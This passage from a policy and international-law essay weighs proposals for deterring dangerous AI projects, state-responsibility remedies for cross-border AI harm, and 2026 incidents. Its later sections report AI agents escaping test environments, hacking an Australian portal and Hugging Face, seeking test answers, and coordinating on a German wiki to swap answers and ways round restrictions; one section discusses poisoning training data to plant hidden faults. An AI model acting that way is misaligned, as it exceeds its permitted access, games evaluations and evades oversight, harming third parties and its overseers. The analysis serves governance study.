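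RAND's alternative is to make attacks pointless. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, stay roughly level in AI, watch each other closely, and harden their infrastructure and societies against misuse and accidents. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also propose making the American AI industry resilient enough that nobody gains by attacking it. Mazarr's plan depends on superintelligence arriving unevenly and over many steps, as he expects, and he concedes that a single sharp threshold could change his assessment.

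Under a resilience approach, the state with the risky project continues it, and people exposed to the risk in other countries pay for their own protection. Supporters of resilience rarely discuss this cost, which the United States can afford but Vanuatu probably can't. Mazarr also suggests hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure, which would protect it from attack but make any later inspection regime much harder to run.

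### A treaty that authorises force

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, called in TIME magazine for an international halt to frontier AI development, and said that participating countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that violated the halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a draft treaty. Member countries would ban training above a fixed compute limit, put nearly all AI chips in monitored buildings, and restrict some research, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues, who are MIRI researchers, think that superintelligence built with current methods could easily kill everyone, and that even a 10 per cent chance of this would justify a halt.

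Article XII covers what the draft calls protective actions:

- **Trigger.** A member may act on "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is working towards superintelligence in breach of the main articles, or is about to.
- **Last resort.** The action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council must come first.
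- **Permitted measures.** Members may sabotage AI development by computer, seize chips, disable facilities, or destroy hardware by military force. They must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which leaves a commander plenty of room.
- **Limits on aims.** Members may not use an action as a pretext for taking territory or resources or for changing a government.
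- **Public statement.** The acting state must explain its purpose, name the activities and assets it is targeting, and say what would make it stop. It can delay the statement for security reasons.
- **Stopping.** The action ends when the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ceased, when the target verifiably gives up or destroys the chips, or when the acting state itself decides that the threat is over.
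- **Review.** The treaty's executive council examines each action and can respond to an abuse, for instance by calling for sanctions.

Other members must not retaliate against an action that meets these conditions or treat it as aggression. A member that has a defence treaty with the target could therefore have promised both to help it and not to retaliate.

Scher and colleagues concede that similar agreements usually leave such threats unspoken. They prefer to write them down because clear consequences deter better and explicit limits make abuse easier to identify. The article is more careful than MAIM, which, as a theory of deterrence, doesn't forbid a government from bombing a data centre and then staying to replace the president. Doing so would plainly violate the article.

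Under the draft, a state can act on its own judgment of the evidence, without a vote, and the council reviews the action only afterwards. A member accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The authors hope this is fast enough that other members will wait for the explanation before acting, but they also say that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

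### States that never joined

Article XII applies to both members and non-members. Its use against a member rests on consent, because the member accepted the rules and the consequences of breaking them. But under the ordinary law of treaties, an agreement cannot impose duties on a state without its consent, so it is hard to see how a country that never signed could act "in violation of" an article that binds only the parties.

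The treaty's definitions make this worse because, under Article II, members assume that any unauthorised AI development above the limits aims at superintelligence. Suppose a company in a non-member state trains a large weather model that exceeds the limit. The treaty's technical body can grant exceptions for safe uses, but this country never agreed to ask for one. Members would therefore assume that the company is trying to build superintelligence. Its government couldn't use the treaty's complaints procedure, because only members may complain that another state has misused a protective action.

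Leaving the organisation does not free a state from the prohibition. The draft recognises a sovereign right to withdraw on 12 months' notice, but the state must first hand over or disable its larger groups of chips, and it remains open to protective actions afterwards.

MIRI's governance team has mostly responded to critics who feared that a halt would fail if some countries stayed out. The team replies that the halt has to reach non-members, because one reckless project anywhere would make everyone else's caution useless. It expects force to be rare. Members would get access to supervised computing, and poorer members would get technical help. Non-members would lose access to advanced chips, which depend on a few suppliers such as TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands, and their existing chips would wear out. The team admits that a state might still rush to build superintelligence if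 it thought it could finish before being stopped, and that others might then abandon the treaty and race too.

The practical answer holds as long as chips stay scarce and frontier training needs many thousands of them, but it does not settle whether outside states have the authority to act. The precedent cited is the UN sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, when the country had already left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But those sanctions came from the Security Council, whose binding decisions every UN member has agreed to accept. The nuclear treaty gave no one permission to bomb reactors in India, Pakistan or Israel, which never joined it. The draft also invokes self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. If that right applies, it would permit the action with or without a new treaty.

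### A council of two

The executive council would begin with only two members, the United States and China. It would set overall policy, appoint the head of the technical body, approve surprise inspections and adopt amendments. Its decisions would need consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's proposals. Other countries could attend some discussions if the council invited them. The technical body could tighten the compute limit immediately for 30 days, and the council could then make the change permanent. A small member country's industry could therefore face new restrictions without that country having had a vote.

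Scher and colleagues defend this as realistic because no halt could work without the two leading AI powers, fewer members can decide faster, and the council can admit others later. The two are also rivals, so each would watch the other closely. Article XII requires no vote, so China could act on evidence of a US violation even if the US objected.

That is a real check on the two leaders, although it depends on one nuclear power being willing to attack another. It does little for other countries. If the consensus rule covers findings of abuse, as it appears to, neither council member could be condemned without its own agreement. The two could overlook each other's breaches and still act together against Brazil or France. Moses's objection to the responsibility to protect, that its tests end up exempting the strongest states, applies here almost unchanged. Adding rotating seats for other regions,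 or barring a state under review from voting on its own case, would weaken the objection but also make Washington and Beijing less likely to sign. The paper already concedes that the political will for its draft does not exist, and the American government's rejection of global AI governance at the Security Council in 2025 suggests that it is far off.

### Pooling the chips

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (2026) proposes combining sabotage with an international organisation. The organisation would bring most of the world's frontier computing into a few remote sites, develop AI there, and let member states use the results for approved purposes. Its model is the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four other countries under a common authority in the 1950s. A minority of members, perhaps 30 per cent, could switch the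 computers off remotely. As a last resort, any state with the means could bomb the sites, including if it thought the wrong people had taken control of the organisation.

Shared sites would address several complaints about the other plans. Rivals could watch a handful of them more easily than dozens of secret ones, and smaller countries would have some power to stop a project. The obvious worry is that one body would control the most powerful technology in the world. According to the proposal, competition would concentrate power anyway, and the separate off-switches would keep the body in check. But each site has to be in some country, and a host government with troops nearby has a kind of control that its partners lack. A low threshold for switching off also lets a minority demand concessions by threatening to stop useful work.

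The proposed means are more troubling. France, Britain and other willing states would announce deliberately vague thresholds, then increasingly pressure countries that kept building advanced AI outside the common system, starting with market restrictions and ending, in an extreme case, with missiles aimed at American data centres. The argument that this need not lead to nuclear war relies partly on Ukraine's strikes inside Russia, which have not drawn a nuclear response. But Ukraine was already fighting off an invasion, while France would be opening hostilities against an ally. The plan also treats resistance to cooperation as a possible sign of hostile intent, much as Vitoria treated a refusal to let the Spanish in as an act of war. Its author is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

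### What each plan assumes about sovereignty

Most of these measures don't depend on sovereignty being conditional. Mazarr's mutual promises and stronger defences are compatible with national control, and refusing to sell chips doesn't require a theory about the buyer's rights. The prediction in *Superintelligence Strategy* could come true even if every target kept its full legal protection, because states can violate rights that the law still recognises.

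If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a bid for dominance amounts to aggression, their justification doesn't require the target state to have lost its sovereignty, because a state may defend itself against an attacker whose sovereignty is intact. If the project is dangerous but not an act of aggression, they need another premise. They could use Taylor's view that a government which knowingly endangers others becomes liable to interference in proportion to the threat.

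The MIRI treaty is an exercise of sovereignty by its members, since states often bind themselves by treaty. The same is true of the multi-sovereign plan once countries have joined. But pressing them to join requires a strong form of conditional sovereignty, in which a state loses protection by staying outside an institution, before it has harmed anyone. Stilz would allow something close to this where a state's cooperation is essential to basic justice, though she has climate agreements in mind rather than military force.

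Enforcing the treaty against non-members has to be justified by either self-defence or the narrow version of conditional sovereignty, under which a state loses protection only over the dangerous activity. Article XII's bans on annexation and regime change fit that version well. But under that version, a state loses protection only if it actually endangers people. This would support action against a real attempt to build superintelligence, but not seizing the chips used for a weather model whose purpose is dangerous only under the treaty's definitions.

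## What international law lets a harmed state do

A state harmed from abroad already has several legal ways to respond, without a new treaty or a doctrine of deterrence. An invented case helps to compare them. A private company in state A runs an AI agent that breaks into hospital networks in state B and shuts down patient records and ventilators, and patients die. B traces the intrusion to the company's servers and sends the logs to A's government, which refuses to investigate the company or make it switch the agent off, and the break-ins continue.

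### Whose act it was

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) contains most of the relevant rules. Courts often cite the articles, although states have never turned them into a treaty. A state is responsible for its own organs, such as its army and police, and for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. It is not automatically responsible for what its citizens and companies do. After members of an international commission marking the Greek-Albanian border were murdered in Greece in 1923, jurists advising the League of Nations concluded that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected to take reasonable measures to prevent it and to pursue the criminals.

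The hospital attack would count as A's own act only if A's government directed or controlled that particular operation. Licensing, subsidising or even owning the company would not be enough. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice did not attribute all the contras' conduct to the United States, although the rebels depended on American support. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later used a looser test, "overall control", to decide whether a conflict was international. Even that test requires a government to help plan and supervise military operations as well as pay for them.

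AI agents raise a further difficulty because they may do things nobody asked for. Suppose A's tax authority had hired the company for a lawful job and the agent attacked the hospitals while doing it. According to the Commission, a state that gives lawful instructions to private parties does not generally take on the risk that the instructions will be carried out unlawfully. But if A's military ran the agent, the attack would be A's act even if the operators had exceeded their orders. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, argues that a state that deploys such a system without adequate testing or supervision should be held responsible for any harm it could reasonably have foreseen, even if nobody intended it.

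A state can also take on responsibility for a private act by acknowledging and adopting it. Refusing to investigate falls short of that, so A's wrong is its failure to take due care. The Commission compares this to the seizure of an embassy, where the host state is responsible for failing to protect the building or regain control of it, but not for what the intruders do. Once B has sent the logs, A can hardly claim it was unaware of the attack. A's best defence is that due diligence is not a binding duty in cyberspace, as several governments maintain. If that is right, A may have broken no law by ignoring the evidence, and B loses some of its strongest options.

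### Unfriendly steps

B can take unfriendly but lawful steps, which lawyers call retorsion, without proving that A broke the law. It can expel A's diplomats, deny visas to the company's executives or stop selling A advanced chips. It can also prosecute the executives under its own criminal law and block the company's traffic on its own networks.

Trade measures need more care because most countries have promised not to ban one another's goods. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the European Community, Australia, Canada and New Zealand restricted trade with it, including by temporarily banning Argentine imports. Other governments disputed whether the national security exception in the world trade agreement covered these restrictions. The European Community also suspended Argentina's rights under separate agreements on textiles and on mutton and lamb, to which the exception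 did not apply. If B has similar agreements with A, it may need one of the legal excuses below to justify a trade ban.

The effect of retorsion also depends on the harmed state's leverage. A small country that buys most of its software from A can expel A's ambassador, but it may have nothing to withhold that A needs.

### Countermeasures

A countermeasure lets B suspend an obligation it owes to A for as long as A fails to stop its own breach and repair the damage. Under Articles 49 to 53, B has to proceed as follows:

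1. It calls on A to stop the breach and make good the damage.
2. It tells A that it has decided to take countermeasures and offers to negotiate. It may act before giving this notice if the matter is urgent, for instance by freezing assets that A could otherwise withdraw within hours.
3. It chooses a measure that is commensurate with its injury, taking into account the gravity of A's wrong and the rights at stake.
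4. It prefers, as far as possible, a measure that it can later reverse.
5. It stops as soon as A complies. It must also pause if the attacks have ended and a court that can bind both states is hearing the dispute, unless A is obstructing the case.

B may not use or threaten force, violate fundamental human rights or interfere with A's embassies. It therefore can't shut down A's hospitals in return. But it could keep A's airlines out despite an aviation treaty, or withhold a payment it owes to A's government.

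The response need not match the wrong exactly. In 1978, France refused to let an American airline switch to a different-sized aircraft in London on flights from the US west coast. The United States ordered a halt to Air France's flights to Los Angeles. An arbitral tribunal accepted this, although Air France would have lost more money than the American airline, because an important principle of American aviation policy was at stake. By contrast, the International Court of Justice held that Czechoslovakia went too far when it diverted the Danube after Hungary abandoned a joint dam project, because this deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common river. In the hospital case, the deaths support a strong response, but A's own wrong is neglect rather than killing, which supports a milder one.

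B's most useful countermeasure might be to break into the company's servers and disable the agent. If this breaches A's sovereignty, B can justify it as a countermeasure as long as it does not amount to a use of force. Cutting off the agent's network access is easier to defend than erasing the model's weights, because the Commission regards irreparable damage as closer to punishment. But if the company rents its servers in state C, B cannot use this justification against C, which has done nothing wrong.

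If the logs turn out to be forged, or a court later finds that A had no duty to act, B becomes the wrongdoer, even if it sincerely believed its case.

### Help from other states

A harmed state's allies can take unfriendly but lawful steps of their own at any time. International law has not settled whether they may also take countermeasures (acts that would otherwise be unlawful) on the harmed state's behalf. In 2001 the International Law Commission found the practice "limited and rather embryonic", and Article 54 of its articles on state responsibility leaves the question open.

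States had sometimes acted as if they had such a right. In 1981, after Poland's government imposed martial law, the United States and several other Western countries suspended the Polish airline's landing rights without following the suspension procedures in their aviation treaties. The United States did the same to the Soviet airline. In 1998, Britain banned Yugoslav flights without the 12 months' notice its treaty required, saying that President Slobodan Milošević had "forfeited the right" to insist on that notice because of his worsening human rights record. Britain's reasoning resembles the narrow version of conditional sovereignty, because Britain denied Yugoslavia one treaty right and left the others in place.

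Estonia said in 2019 that other states could take countermeasures to support the victim of a cyber operation, but France rejected this view the same year. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, many countries that Russia had not attacked froze its central bank's reserves, which strengthened the case for allowing such countermeasures. But aggression, like genocide, wrongs every state, while A's failure to restrain one company mainly wrongs B. The hospital case would therefore be a poor basis for extending the practice.

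### Necessity

B could plead necessity even if A had done nothing wrong and had taken every reasonable precaution. B could also plead it against the blameless state C. Under Article 25, B's act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the state it affects or of the international community. B cannot rely on necessity if it contributed substantially to the danger, or if the obligation it is breaking excludes necessity as an excuse.

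The Commission's examples include the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British waters. After other remedies had failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. It gave no legal justification, and no government protested.

Hungary was less successful when it pleaded necessity. In 1977 it had agreed with Czechoslovakia to build a system of dams on the Danube at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. It stopped work in 1989, arguing that the project threatened the environment and Budapest's drinking water. In 1997 the International Court of Justice accepted that necessity is part of customary law and that Hungary had an essential interest in its environment. But the Court found that Hungary had not shown that the peril was sufficiently certain and imminent. Hungary could also have dealt with the problems by other means, such as treating the water,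 even if this cost more, and it had helped to bring the situation about. The Court added that a distant peril can still count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable.

B's case is stronger than Hungary's because its patients are dying now. The hardest condition to meet is that B's act must be the only way to protect them. If B can protect its hospitals by taking them offline, it must do that first, even if it is inconvenient. Entering the company's servers becomes easier to justify if the hospitals can't work offline or if the agent is already inside their systems. Even then, B could not shut down a data centre that A's hospitals depend on, and it might owe compensation for losses it caused. The UN Charter, not Article 25, determines when states may use force abroad.

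### When B may use force

Without A's consent or the Security Council's authorisation, B may use force on A's territory only in self-defence against an armed attack. *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (Schmitt and Pakkam, 2024) surveys government statements and finds wide agreement that a computer operation can be an armed attack if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional one. New Zealand gives the example of an operation that disables a nuclear reactor's cooling and kills people. An operation that killed many hospital patients would probably qualify, but one that only made records unavailable for a day probably would not. France, Singapore and NATO would also judge a series of smaller attacks by the same attacker as a whole. Most states that have addressed the issue reserve the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, but the United States applies it to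 any illegal use of force.

Governments also disagree about whether a private group can commit an armed attack. Brazil and the African Union say a state must be responsible for the attack, a view the International Court of Justice has supported. The United States, Germany, Denmark, Italy, Poland and Britain accept self-defence against private attackers. France generally sides with Brazil but made an exception for Islamic State, which it described as having the characteristics of a quasi-state.

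This debate grew out of terrorism, where the attackers meant to kill. If the company's agent malfunctioned and nobody at the company meant to harm a hospital, it is doubtful that anyone attacked B. The United States lists the actor's intent among the factors to consider. Marques gives more weight to effects and foreseeability, but writes about states that deploy AI themselves.

A state that has suffered an armed attack by private actors abroad still needs a legal justification for using force in the state they operate from. The United States and some other governments rely on the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, under which the victim may strike the attackers if that state will not or cannot stop them. The American version requires the victim to make a good-faith effort to get that state's consent first, and to take reasonable care to target only the attackers. France and Brazil reject the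 doctrine because, in their view, a state's failure to control its territory can justify peaceful measures but not force.

A has refused to act, so it counts as unwilling under the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. Israel relied on similar arguments in Lebanon in 1981, as did Turkey in northern Iraq in 1996 and the United States when it killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011. Terranova, in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, worries more about states that try and fail. Terranova expects that the poorest countries will often be unable to stop AI-enabled attacks from their territory, and would therefore remove "unable" from the doctrine. This fits Taylor's view that a state forfeits nothing by failing for lack of means. Under the narrower doctrine, B would have no right to use force against attackers in a country unable to stop them, but could still offer that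 country help or plead necessity for milder steps.

Any force must also be necessary and proportionate. If B can stop the agent through a network connection, it may not bomb the building where the agent runs.

If the agent has become inactive and B expects it to return, B would have to rely on anticipatory self-defence. The traditional test comes from the *Caroline* incident of 1837, when British forces crossed from Canada into the United States and destroyed a ship supplying Canadian rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Australia prefers a looser test, which is also the majority view in the Tallinn Manual, an influential study of cyber law. This test would let a state act when an attacker is clearly committed to an armed attack and the victim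 would lose its last chance of an effective defence by waiting. Australia argues that a cyberattack may take only a split second, so a victim that waits for it to begin can't stop it. The African Union calls anticipatory self-defence itself controversial.

### The Security Council

The Security Council has the widest powers. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it may order sanctions or authorise force once it finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can find a threat to the peace even when no one has committed a wrong. In 2014 the Council called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, although no state had caused it unlawfully.

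The Council could therefore order A to shut down the agent without deciding whether A had breached a duty of care. It could also require every UN member to stop supplying the company. But any permanent member can veto such a resolution, so B is unlikely to get one if A is a permanent member or a close ally of one. B does not have to suspend its countermeasures while the Council considers the matter, because the Commission does not count the Council as a court.

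### Breaking into a training facility

Whether a state needs a legal excuse to secretly enter a computer system abroad depends on what sovereignty forbids. In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, Kurosaki (2026) divides governments into three camps. France and the African Union treat any unauthorised access by a foreign state as a violation. Japan and most Western states see a violation only if the intrusion causes physical damage, loss of function or interference with inherently governmental work. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is currently a separate rule in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided committing itself.

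These positions can give different answers about an attack on a facility that trains AI. Stealing model weights violates sovereignty for the first camp but not for the second, because the originals keep working. Disabling the cooling so that the computers stop would be a violation for both. Poisoning the training data, or corrupting it so that the model learns hidden faults, is harder to classify. Researchers showed that an attacker could have poisoned parts of the data behind major AI models for as little as $60. The damage may stay hidden until a particular input triggers it months later, so the victim may be unable to prove any loss of function when the intrusion occurs.

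The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, by the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, considers whether the United States could lawfully sabotage China's AI development by poisoning data. They conclude that this is unlikely to be a use of force. It could be unlawful intervention if it aimed to dictate China's policy or deprive it of a protected prerogative, but they think a carefully designed operation could avoid this. They do not recommend such operations.

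Their conclusion holds only if sovereignty does not prohibit all unauthorised access. On the African Union's view, the operation would be unlawful as soon as the hackers got in. The permissive view also disadvantages the United States, which has much to lose from theft and sabotage of its AI. If a foreign state secretly copied an American company's model weights, Washington would have no clear legal wrong to cite and therefore no clear basis for countermeasures. This is Kurosaki's paradox. He thinks customary law is moving towards the strict view. Powerful states continue to hack one another, but he argues that they do not weaken the rule when they deny an intrusion instead of claiming a right to it. That is a fair point about China and Russia, but the rule is still hard to call settled when the United States and Britain have declined to accept it.

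Under the permissive view, B could lawfully switch off the agent quietly without following the steps required for a countermeasure. The early, secret stages of the sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors predict would also be easier to defend legally than the later ones.

### If nobody has been hurt yet

Suppose instead that the company has only announced a training run. B's scientists think the finished model could disable hospitals anywhere, the company disagrees, and A lets the work go ahead.

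B can still protest, refuse to trade and go to the Security Council. It mostly cannot take countermeasures, because these require a previous wrong, and in the International Law Commission's view (2001) A has not yet breached its duty to prevent the harm. If A failed to give B an assessment or notice that it owed, B could take countermeasures only to obtain that assessment or notice, and they would have to be proportionate to that failure, not to the catastrophe B fears.

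B would also find necessity very hard to establish. The Commission requires the peril to be "objectively established and not merely apprehended as possible". Some scientific uncertainty is acceptable if the evidence clearly establishes the danger, but B's forecast is still disputed. B also has lawful alternatives, such as strengthening its hospitals' defences.

Self-defence is unavailable even under the looser test of imminence, because a company that wants to sell a model is not clearly committed to attacking anyone. If the fear is that the developer will lose control of the model, there is no human attacker. The Lieber Institute article calls it extremely unlikely that China's AI development could count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. The MIRI draft treaty's appeal to self-defence therefore has little support in existing law when the target is a training run in a country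 that never joined. Critics raised a similar objection about imminence when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

Covert sabotage of the training run could be lawful only on the permissive view of sovereignty, and only if it avoided both force and coercion. Otherwise B has to persuade A, put economic pressure on it or win over the Security Council. Being limited to these options may be acceptable when B can recover from the first attack and respond afterwards, but they are much less useful against a danger that could destroy B's ability to respond.

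| Measure | Precondition | Who may act |
|---|---|---|
| Retorsion, such as expelling diplomats or refusing to sell chips | No treaty or other obligation forbids the step | Any state |
| Countermeasures short of force | A previous wrong by the target state, a demand that it comply, and a proportionate response | The injured state; the rights of other states are unsettled |
| Necessity | A grave and imminent peril to an essential interest, with no other way to avert it | The state pleading necessity, even against a blameless state |
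| Self-defence | An armed attack, or an imminent one on most governments' view | The victim, and states it asks for help |
| Force against private attackers under "unwilling or unable" | An armed attack by a private group, and a host state that will not or cannot stop it | The victim, according to the United States and others; France and Brazil disagree |
| Chapter VII sanctions or force | A Security Council finding of a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or aggression | The Council, and states acting under its decision |
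| Covert intrusion without another legal excuse | No force or coercion, and no breach of sovereignty | Any state on the permissive view; no state on the strict view |

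## AI incidents that crossed borders in 2026

The hospital case is fictional, but in 2026 AI agents at American companies broke into outside computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. At least one of those systems belonged to a foreign government. The known damage abroad is small, and the affected governments have mostly raised the incidents with the companies rather than with the United States.

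### An Australian health portal and a German wiki

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got past the access controls of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with aggregate figures from the national health insurance scheme. This account comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. The agent retrieved some non-public data, read parts of internal files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

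OpenAI discovered the breach only when it reviewed billions of past agent runs. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company did not tell Australia until four weeks later, when it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after that. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September.

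The other known foreign target was DseWiki, a German site for programmers that anyone can edit. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used it as a message board to swap answers to test questions and ways around their restrictions. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that four researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents. When the site's moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents made backup copies.

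OpenAI did not announce this incident. The researchers found the messages in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity, and published their findings on 4 September. A Reuters report, carried in NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, cites two people who said OpenAI officials had known for weeks. The researchers also found attempts to tamper with the site itself, which Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London considered attempted hacking. OpenAI disagreed. According to Bénin Web TV's *OpenAI : l'UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné*, the company later acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards, but disputed some of the researchers' interpretations.

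### Breaches with no clear border

The most damaging intrusion may have been largely domestic. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models that had weaker safeguards than its public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models, running as agents, escaped their isolated test environment and searched for answers to the test. They broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and has French founders. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

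Anthropic announced on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. A configuration error had connected the tests to the real internet, and the models treated their targets as part of the exercise, according to *An OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website. Why does it matter?* in The Indian Express. Anthropic reported a fourth incident on 9 September, and Meta disclosed a similar one. In October the European Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic whether their breaches had affected any organisation in the European Union.

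It is also unclear which country the agents were running in. OpenAI runs such tests on virtual computers in the cloud, and the German site's logs pointed to Microsoft's cloud service, which has data centres in dozens of countries. The United States can regulate all three developers wherever their servers are, so it is the obvious state to hold to a duty of care. But another country could also owe that duty if the computers were in its territory.

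### Complaints to the companies

Albanese complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He told reporters that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform his government and that the form of the notice was unacceptable, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). When a journalist asked whether another state was behind the hack, he said there was "no suggestion of foreign actors", evidently meaning foreign governments, since OpenAI is a foreign company.

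Australia could have gone further and asked the US government to investigate the hack and make sure OpenAI prevented a repeat. It could have done so without accusing the United States of the hack. A refusal would have given Australia a stronger complaint against the United States, and perhaps a basis for countermeasures if due diligence is binding in cyberspace. There is no public sign that Australia made such a request.

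On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans to change Australian law to introduce mandatory safety standards, a deadline for reporting incidents, and a regulator that can evaluate AI models and impose large penalties. It will also consider making it a crime for a company to fail to prevent serious wrongdoing by its models. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the AI agent had broken no existing law, and that the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The new rules will be easiest to enforce against companies with staff or assets in Australia, and prosecuting managers in California would probably require American help.

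Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, also asked OpenAI directly for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences, and for the details of the attack so that others could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*.

OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot". It locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible, required closer monitoring of tests and paused some training in August. After a research model gained limited internet access, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI itself decided on both pauses and on when the work was safe to resume.

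The United States, as host, showed little interest in new controls. AFP's *Thousands of OpenAI agents took over German website, researchers say* (2026) notes that the Trump administration had resisted calls for oversight modelled on nuclear inspections and aviation safety, and had made opposition to AI regulation central to its agenda. The US hotline agreement with China treats AI accidents as a matter between governments, but it gives Australia and Germany no right to any information.

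### The European Commission's inquiries

The European Union has gone furthest towards acting against the developers. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including cyberattacks and loss of human control, and to report serious incidents without undue delay. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order providers to restrict models or withdraw them from the European market, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

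OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about the first incidents before going public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers, and on 7 September it said OpenAI had sent it a report about the German website. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the breaches.

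On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision might slip to January. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

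The companies' best legal defence may be that the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release drove the Hugging Face breach. If the exemption covers everything a developer does with such a model, European regulators have no authority over it until the company decides to sell it, even if the model has already broken into European computers.

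The same Act, however, requires providers to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggest that the incidents could show a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI also says that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol copied some of Hugging Face's private data, so the exemption would protect the company less if that model was already on sale in Europe. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions either, but the Act defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose, which fits an escaped agent poorly.

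The Commission's position seems much stronger against a company that already sells advanced models in Europe and develops their successors in the same laboratories than against one that sells nothing in Europe.

### Whether the harm was significant

None of these incidents clearly caused "significant" harm abroad, as the International Law Commission's 2001 articles use the term. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, called the impact "relatively minor". The government closed the portal and moved its data to a safer system, and the German site's moderator had many pages to clear. Hugging Face suffered more, but any harm within the United States falls outside rules on cross-border damage. The articles also require physical consequences, and nobody has reported any.

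The Australian agent was doing ordinary research, not taking a hacking test, and it carried on after the website refused it access. Marles said the data had not been behind "a particularly high fence". Many hospitals and water companies also run old systems with weak defences, and a similar agent could do far more damage there without anyone intending it.

### What the United States could have known

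Whether the United States is responsible for failing to prevent these incidents depends on what it knew or should have known. The German and Australian incidents happened before the first public disclosure in July. Even OpenAI's leaders had an incomplete picture. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a security incident on 5 July did not realise what this meant.

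That makes it hard to show that the US government knew. Whether it should have known is more open to debate. American developers had been testing models for hacking skill because they thought it might be dangerous, and the government could have required them to report escapes from test environments. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

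Since July, American officials can no longer say that nobody foresaw an AI agent leaving a test and entering a stranger's computers. If a similar escape hurts people abroad in 2027, their government could cite the 2026 disclosures as warnings and ask what the United States did about them.

### Violating sovereignty by accident

In *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state*, published on EJIL: Talk! on 2 October 2026, the international lawyer Tsvetelina van Benthem observes that the incidents so far have involved companies dealing with one another or with governments. She then imagines a state using an AI model to defend itself. The model mounts an operation that interferes with another state's sovereignty, without the knowledge of the people who deployed it. The scenario raises the question of whether the other state has a legal complaint if nobody intended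 the interference.

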